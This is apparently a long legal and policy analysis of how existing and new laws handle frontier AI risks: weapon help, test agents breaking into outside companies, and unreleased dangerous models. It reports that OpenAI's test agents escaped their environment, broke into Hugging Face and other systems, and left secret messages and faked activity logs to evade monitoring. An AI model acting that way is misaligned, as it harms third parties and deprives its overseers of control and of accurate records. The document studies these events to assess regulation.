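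The institute's findings are about uses of AI, so they weaken the case for regulating AI by use, even judged by that approach's own aims. A bank that uses a model to reject a loan applicant unfairly has a powerful regulator, while a warehouse that uses the same model to reject a job applicant may never hear from one. The rejected job applicant can sue under equality law, but only if they discover that a model was involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the law "patchy and confused" in its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It also objects that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses often have less money and are less able to spot the risk.

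Regulators' resources are just as uneven. The FCA, which charges fees to the firms it supervises, needed £755 million for 2024/25. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law across the whole economy, reported that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016, a cut of about 35% after inflation. The FCA had more than 40 times as much money to cover a single sector, although only part of either budget goes to AI. Ofcom, which is better placed than most, said in 2024 that it employed about 60 AI experts.

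In February 2024 the government offered £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. It had asked just over a dozen of them to publish plans for AI, so an equal split would have given each less than £800,000. The Commons science committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" that May.

### Parliament's call for a bill and the government's answer

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year. It wants an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, and Rijo lists its main proposals. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Everyone in the supply chain, including developers, would have to carry out due diligence. The bill would also ban the development of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and serious harm, including by escaping human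 control. The committee proposed a single AI regulator to enforce the bill.

Most of the committee's evidence concerns harm from the use of AI, such as profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. The proposed ban on very powerful systems would apply earlier, to a developer before any bank or hospital had the model. It is also the least developed proposal. Somebody would have to decide which systems might escape control, and the committee leaves the details to a public consultation.

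The business committee's November report focuses on frontier models and lists ten gaps in British law. They include weak controls on training and internal use, and the lack of any legal right to access models, any duty to report incidents, or any power to halt a deployment. These gaps would all remain even if every sector regulator did its present job perfectly.

Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was still examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, with "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's reply to the human rights committee stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), which dates the reply to 20 November, six days after the deadline. In Open Rights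 Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, campaigners still complained that there had been no reply.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham took a more urgent tone before a committee of MPs on 30 November. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute stressed its uncertainty. He set out four principles: humans keep control, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. Burnham wants G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles at their summit in November 2027.

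Business Quarter reports that, when asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. The government has no timetable for a bill. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the companies that have signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles. No British regulator has the job of enforcing these pledges.

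The government has a fair reason to put international agreement first. The business committee accepts that American and Chinese firms, which British law does not easily reach, develop most of the leading models. A British licensing rule for training models would not bind a laboratory in San Francisco. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain could set conditions for selling a model in the country, as it already does for medicines. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

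### Australia's decision to rely on existing law

Australia settled on much the same approach after considering a different one. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models. The guardrails would have put duties on developers regardless of what their customers did. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, urged the government to pause the plan until it had checked where existing law fell short.

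Australia's National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, dropped the mandatory guardrails. The government will continue to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators, and ministers will consider new rules where they find specific gaps. The plan also set aside A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. Like its British counterpart, the institute cannot compel a company to do anything.

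Australian regulators can still be strict within their fields. From March 2026, industry codes registered by the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, require chatbot providers to keep sexual material and encouragement of self-harm away from children. But no sector regulator had obvious jurisdiction over the June incident at the Medicare statistics portal, because OpenAI's agent was neither a medical device nor a service for Australians.

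### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that a medical device is safe before it goes on sale. Software can be a device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency judges that intention mainly from what the company claims, though it can also consider how the company designs and promotes the product.

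A start-up that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs the FDA's permission. The agency had not authorised any mental health device that used generative AI by November 2025, when its outside advisers met to discuss such products. A general-purpose chatbot can discuss a patient's depression without that permission, because its developer sells it as a general assistant.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports doctors' decisions. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency would not pursue services that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google, for giving an inaccurate answer. The next day OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records. OpenAI said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT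 about health and wellness.

The FDA's restraint makes some sense. Medical encyclopedias also contain mistakes, and the agency could not approve every answer a chatbot might give about a headache. It also has fewer staff for this work, since the government announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs. But intended use is a poor measure of risk for a product with so many uses. The chatbot that the most people use for medical advice can have the fewest duties under medical device law if its developer words its claims carefully. The MHRA's similar test has the same weakness.

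### Harm in use and harm before use

There is a good case for regulating AI by use. An invented fact is harmless in a short story but may kill someone in a prescription, and a model's developer cannot know in advance which the model will be used to write. The MHRA knows what a dangerous dose looks like and the FCA knows how lenders mistreat borrowers, while a new AI authority would have to learn both. Sector regulators also already have legal powers, which apply whatever country a model comes from because the banks and hospitals using it are in Britain.

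Experts also continue to disagree about what risks the models themselves pose, how likely those risks are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The first gap the business committee lists is that nobody has defined which risks are acceptable. A sector regulator can avoid much of this argument by asking whether a particular patient or borrower was treated properly.

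This argument is convincing for the loan, the hospital record and the group chat, but it fails for a model that a developer is still testing. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running in a London laboratory, no sector regulator would have supervised the test. If they had broken into a bank, the FCA would have asked why the bank's defences failed. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government wants to pass, similarly focuses on the defences of potential victims. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), it will toughen security rules for essential services such as energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties do not require a developer to contain its agents.

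Seven weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. The business committee answered in November that Britain has no mandatory system for reporting them.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, may come closest to having a suitable power. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect outsiders as well as staff from risks their work creates. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors need only prove a possible danger to the public, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. The Act can therefore apply where there is no customer, product or injury, and inspectors can order a dangerous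 activity to stop.

But it protects people's health and safety, so it would not cover stolen datasets. It might cover a laboratory whose agents could plausibly shut down a hospital's computers, but inspectors would have to show that the software posed a real risk of injury, and most of them have never had to assess such software. It also applies mainly to work in Great Britain, while most frontier laboratories are in the United States.

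A supporter of regulation by use could reply that running a model inside a laboratory is also a use, and that Britain lacks a regulator for the sector where it happens. That is a reasonable extension of the theory, but it would mean supervising developers directly, which the 2023 white paper tried to avoid.

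## Catastrophic misuse and loss of control tested against each mandate

The mandates described so far work best when a product is on the market and has injured someone who bought it. Three hypothetical cases show how they would apply to the dangers people fear most from frontier models.

- In the weapon case, a publicly available chatbot gives one user, acting alone, decisive help towards making a biological weapon. The conversation is purely scientific and mentions no identifiable person, and the developer has made no false claims about its product.
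- In the break-in case, agents that a developer is testing internally attack an outside company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
- In the hidden model case, a developer trains a model on scientific data until it can design dangerous viruses, and never releases it. The model has hurt nobody so far, but an employee could misuse it or a thief could copy it.

Suppose all three happen in a country where the privacy authority has the GDPR's powers, the consumer agency has the FTC's powers, and the sector regulators resemble Britain's.

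| Case | Authority | Trigger present? | Protects the victim? | Can act before harm? | Removes the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Privacy authority | Only for the user's account data | No | Yes, but only over data | No |
| Weapon | Consumer agency | Doubtful | Possibly | Yes, if it can show that injury is likely | Yes for a hosted chatbot, no for downloaded copies |
| Weapon | Sector regulator | No | No | No | No |
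| Break-in | Privacy authority | Only if the agents obtain or leak personal data | Only people in the data | Yes, through security duties | Partly |
| Break-in | Consumer agency | Arguable | Arguable | Yes, if earlier escapes make injury likely | Yes, if the order specifies containment measures |
| Break-in | Sector regulator | Only if the victim is a regulated firm | Yes, in that firm's field | Yes, over the firm's defences | No |
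| Hidden model | Privacy authority | Perhaps, through names or patients' data | Only people in the data | Yes, but only over data | Only if it can order erasure |
| Hidden model | Consumer agency | Probably not | Not unless injury is likely | It can demand information | Unlikely |
| Hidden model | Sector regulator | Probably not | Possibly, under workplace safety law | Possibly, under workplace safety law | Possibly, under workplace safety law |

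### Where the answers are open to dispute

The privacy authority has some connection to the weapon case because the developer probably holds the user's email address and a record of the conversation, both of which are personal data. But here the GDPR protects the would-be attacker, and the authority could object only to how the developer handled that person's data.

The FTC has a better argument in the weapon case than one might expect. It cannot allege deception without a misleading claim or omission, so it would have to rely on unfairness. People could not reasonably avoid harm from a pathogen, and the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness counts a significant risk of concrete harm as substantial injury. After *Neovi*, the victims need not be the developer's customers.

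*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of current US government powers by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that the FTC might treat the release of a model without recognised safety practices as unfair. It also reports the view that Section 5 would be an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development, which the FTC has not traditionally handled. The developer would also argue that the harm depended on a criminal misusing its product. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made much the same argument for Rytr, the company behind the fake review tool. A case seems legally possible but unlikely under his leadership.

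Even a successful order might come too late. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people who have downloaded them can keep using them.

In the break-in case, the consumer agency's power to act depends on whether a court counts a hacked company's losses as injury to consumers. Whether the privacy authority can act depends on whether the agents find personal data.

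The hidden model might involve personal data after all. Scientific papers carry their authors' names, and medical datasets can include patients' genomes, which get special protection under the GDPR. If the developer used those genomes unlawfully, the authority might order it to erase the model. Erasure would remove the hazard, but only by accident, and the developer could train an equally dangerous replacement on virus genomes alone.

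The consumer agency could at least find out that the hidden model exists. LawAI points out that Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand confidential business information for an industry study without alleging wrongdoing. But to stop the work, it would need evidence of likely injury to consumers.

Among sector regulators, only the workplace safety regulator could plausibly claim authority over the hidden model, because British law lets it act on a possible danger to the public. It would have to argue that a file on a company's servers creates such a danger, even though any harm depends on somebody stealing or misusing the file. No court appears to have interpreted the law that broadly.

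### Whether criminal law covers the weapon case

Opponents of new AI regulation could reply that these gaps hardly matter, because regulators enforce only part of the law. Making a biological weapon and hacking a company are already crimes, and injured people can sue.

Criminal law does cover the user thoroughly in the weapon case. American law forbids knowingly developing, producing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, and also punishes attempts and threats. Police who learn of the plan can therefore arrest the user before anyone falls ill. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 similarly bans developing, making, acquiring or keeping such weapons.

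Prosecutors would find it much harder to convict the developer. The American statute also punishes anyone who knowingly helps "a foreign state or any organization" obtain a biological weapon, but this user is acting alone. Another federal law forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a crime or knows that the pupil does.

The general law on aiding and abetting requires the helper to have wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, contrasts two prosecutions:

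- Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Prosecutors won convictions of three of its officers, and two others pleaded guilty.
- FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given those pharmacies the same service as its other customers.

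A chatbot's developer looks more like FedEx, because it offers everyone the same product. The comparison is imperfect, since FedEx carried parcels while a chatbot may correct a user's specific mistakes. Just Security treats such detailed, targeted help as evidence of intent. But here the help comes from software, so a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who intended to assist the user unless an employee knew about the conversation.

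The US government can also ask a civil court to stop conduct that the biological weapons statute forbids. LawAI considers whether the government could use this power to block the release of a model that would help people make such weapons. This would stop the developer before release, which none of the three regulators can clearly do. But the government has never used the statute in this way, and a court might not accept that releasing a general-purpose model amounts to "knowingly" assisting anyone. A developer's own test results could help prove knowledge, which would give developers a reason to test less.

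The hidden model probably falls outside these criminal laws because a model is not a biological agent and its developer is doing research, not preparing a weapon.

### Hacking law and intent

Computer crime law fits the break-in case better because it protects the owner of a hacked computer even if the owner is nobody's customer. The difficulty is that, as Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

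Experts disagree about how serious this obstacle is. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would make them read like an indictment with a confession. But Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not pursue a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

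Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks that only the first company this happened to can plead ignorance, and that after several incidents another one is at least "knowing". His argument gets stronger as escapes accumulate, but a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that they are inside Hugging Face's servers.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way around the problem in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's client alert. One provision of the Act punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit vulnerabilities and leaves it with internet access.

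That describes recklessness well enough, but this provision covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional. The precedents Cohen and colleagues cite do not solve this problem. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program damaged university and military computers. In a 2021 case, a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. Both defendants meant to put their code on other people's machines, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a test environment.

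A case is much easier when the company knows where its software is going, as a dispute over a shopping agent shows. *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes how a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, finding "strong evidence" that it had violated federal and Californian hacking law. Perplexity, which had deliberately sent its agent to Amazon's site, appealed.

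Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI in September under the state's computer crime statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

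The rule removes an excuse, but the nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It seems to be preparing to prove this. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

European law has the same weakness. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access is an offence only if the intruder knows it is unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional intrusions. It also requires them to hold a company liable if poor supervision let a person under its authority commit one for the company's benefit, but an AI agent is not legally a person.

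If an escaped AI agent killed somebody, prosecutors could use homicide laws that require awareness of a danger but not intent to harm. Just Security recounts the case of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian convicted after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents. A developer whose agents had often escaped before might face a similar argument.

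Juries and prosecutors have been more lenient with companies. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fatal fire in one of its Pinto cars. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but found no basis for charging the company.

Criminal law can influence conduct before anyone commits a crime. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record their risk assessments, and who approved them, whenever they reduce a model's safeguards for a test. Keeping these records may make some managers more careful, although the advice is also meant to give the company a defence. Prosecutors cannot inspect the test environment in advance to see whether the assessment was right.

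### What injured people could recover

Negligence law does not require intent, so it could cover a developer that fails to take reasonable precautions. Victims in the weapon case would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its failure contributed to their injuries. A foreseeable crime by the user would not automatically excuse the developer. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a death after its contest led teenage listeners to race each other on public roads.

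A claim that the developer aided the attack would be weaker. According to Just Security, the Supreme Court held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that providing a generic service that terrorists later misuse does not count as aiding them under federal antiterrorism law.

New EU product liability rules are more favourable to victims. They apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, and do not require proof of negligence. An injured person must still show that the product was defective, and a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's scientifically correct answer can be a defect. The rules compensate only individuals, so they would not help the hacked company in the break-in case.

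That company could sue for negligence, but it might not recover all its costs. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover purely financial losses from a gas leak that had not damaged their property. A hacked company would therefore want to show damage to its systems or data. The federal hacking law also allows civil claims, but they raise the same problem of intent.

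Nobody could claim damages for the hidden model until it caused harm. The threat of damages might also deter a developer too little in the weapon case, because an epidemic could cause losses far greater than the company's assets and insurance could cover. Once losses are large enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose nothing more if the losses grow.

### Controls on biological materials

Biosecurity law provides the best support for the claim that existing law is enough, because it can stop an attack before anyone is hurt. Even a user with excellent instructions needs materials, and after the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave federal departments power over the possession, use and transfer of listed dangerous agents and toxins. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also check orders against databases of known pathogens.

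These controls work whether the user learned from a chatbot or a textbook. But the federal programme covers only listed agents, and screening of DNA orders has been partly voluntary. The American screening framework of 2024 applied to recipients of federal research funding, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary.

The controls also leave the model unchanged, so it can still help the next user. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI regulation, argues that developers are better placed than users to deal with dangerous capabilities. Unlike a DNA supplier, a developer can change the training data or teach the model to refuse.

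LawAI examines whether the US health department could extend its power over dangerous agents to AI models, since the statute refers broadly to "safeguard and security measures to prevent access". The department reads its powers much more narrowly, and LawAI expects that courts would reject a licensing scheme for models based on that phrase alone. LawAI ranks the weapons statutes and the dangerous agents programme last among the eleven groups of powers it considers. More broadly, its short answer is that existing law would not let the government track and license frontier models.

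### Missing law, missing information and missing skill

Only some of these problems need new legislation. The clearest legal gap concerns the hidden model, because none of the regulators has firm grounds to make its developer secure it or stop work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, writes that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, even though three states have passed frontier AI laws. In the weapon case, the law covers the attacker, but the developer's duty to keep its model from helping is uncertain.

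The British government also "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, which Gevao summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The centre wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model. A year after the report, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

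Missing information is at least as big a problem in the break-in case. Cohen and colleagues report that when Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, two of the three had not noticed. Organisations cannot call the police or sue over a break-in they don't know about.

Mandatory reporting would help, but only if it covers the right events. The EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The article suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may partly explain why.

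Someone also has to follow up on reports. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into models that companies use internally. Most countries would need legislation for all of this, so regulators who lack information often also lack the legal power to get it.

Regulators' lack of expertise is a different problem, because a government can hire experts under existing law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* finds that many British regulators lack technical knowledge of AI, as well as resources and powers. In the weapon case, an agency would need both biologists and AI engineers to judge whether the chatbot's help was decisive or only repeated what a student could find in a library. LawAI doubts that the US health department has the resources or expertise to oversee frontier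 models in general, but thinks it might be able to oversee specialised tools for drug discovery and gene editing.

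## Frontier AI laws and national security powers

Older privacy, consumer and sector laws have the least reach over a dangerous model that its developer keeps in-house. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that apply to the model or its developer directly, without depending on personal data or an injured consumer. The US federal government had no such law in June 2026, when it forced a company to withdraw two models. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the European and Californian laws.

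### What the EU requires of the most capable models

Most of the EU AI Act regulates uses of AI, such as recruitment, and leaves enforcement largely to national authorities. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and the European Commission enforces it through its AI Office. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could seriously harm, for example, public health or security across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

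The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists what the developer of such a model must do:

- notify the Commission;
- evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a code of practice that spells out these duties. The risks a developer must assess under the code include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a chatbot on sale in Europe gives someone decisive help with a pathogen, the Commission can ask whether the developer tested for that and what it did about the results. No privacy, consumer or sector regulator clearly has that power. But developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so a company that tested carefully and judged wrongly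 may still have complied.

The EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains. The Commission can now require a developer to hand over documents, open a model for testing or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

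The AI Office is small for this job. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The European Commission is also setting up a European capacity to evaluate models for cybersecurity and expects it to be working in 2027.

### Whether the research exemption covers the attacks

The attacks of summer 2026 began in tests, and the EU AI Act has an exemption for testing. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the law should support innovation and respect the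 freedom of science. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers conclude the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach.

There is a strong case that the research exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act applies to OpenAI's research prototype. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which gives an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as covering everything before deployment, whether inside or outside the company, though it sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models.

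Andrš nevertheless warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market. The use has to be essential to a product or service for other people, or affect the rights of people in the EU. It might qualify if OpenAI's staff relied on the prototype to write the code behind ChatGPT, but a hacking test on its own probably wouldn't.

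The guidelines also treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, as a single model. If the prototype was built on the same run as a model on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the two are the same model.

OpenAI has a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it released that model in the same month as the attack. The Commission says developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, so at least some duties must apply during development. The Commission accepts this in its questions and answers, according to Lexis+, a legal information service. Article 55 of the Act also requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use.

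Recital 97 in the preamble to the EU AI Act states that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", but the next sentence excludes models used solely for research before they reach the market. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition fits OpenAI's accident badly because, although its agents broke into a real company, OpenAI meant to keep them inside a simulation.

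The Commission may be able to act without regulating the test itself. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report whose sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, OpenAI's fault would be selling powerful models in Europe without properly assessing what they could do, and the attack would be evidence of that. This looks like the Commission's best argument, since the duty applies to a company that already sells models in Europe.

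It would not work against a developer that sells nothing in Europe, or whose secret model has no connection to a product sold there. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap and traces it to early legislators who pictured a finished model.

The reporting duty also has a gap. The Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A "serious incident" has to involve death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a developer catches an escaped agent before it does damage, the incident may meet none of these conditions, even though it is the kind of warning a regulator would most want.

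### The Commission's first cases

Huxiu reports that on 29 August the Commission confirmed that it had sent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and some 30 other providers its first formal requests for information under these rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin writes that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

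Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Stanciuc adds that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

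On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". If it goes ahead, the companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, which would then have to decide how far the exemption extends.

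### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The argument about the market largely does not arise under it, because the law applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

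These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The state should therefore learn something about a dangerous model that a company never releases, which no older mandate ensures. But SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the work. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

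The law also sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the law simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

An early dispute over California's AI safety law showed how much depends on the wording of a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous". Developers take on more legal risk by writing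 a strict framework than a vague one, because violations of a vague framework are harder to establish.

### Why the attack was not reportable in California

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of incident, all of which require actual harm. The statute also includes a fourth, which concerns deception by the model.

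| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Not met, because the attack injured nobody |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | Not met, because the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but the attack injured nobody |
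| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's agents did two of these things, but far below that scale. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) also notes an exclusion for information that the public can find elsewhere in substantially similar form, which a developer would probably rely on if its chatbot had helped someone build a weapon.

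Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later said, in a statement quoted by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Snow was plainly right about the first three categories, but the fourth is less clear. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The statute excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents evading their developer together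 might well show that, though OpenAI could point to how little damage they did.

Snow also spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports on what the agents had done. The law relies on the developer to recognise and report an incident. If the developer reads the definition of an incident narrowly, the state may have to judge the case from press reports.

### Attempts to strengthen the law

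On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously fought. It had also opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It would define such incidents as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

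That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, where the agents got into customers' datasets. It would fit other dangers less well, since an agent could shut down a hospital's computers without revealing anything confidential. OpenAI's proposal also says little about agents that defeat the developer's monitoring without reaching anyone else, although the company separately asked for stronger protection of internal security controls.

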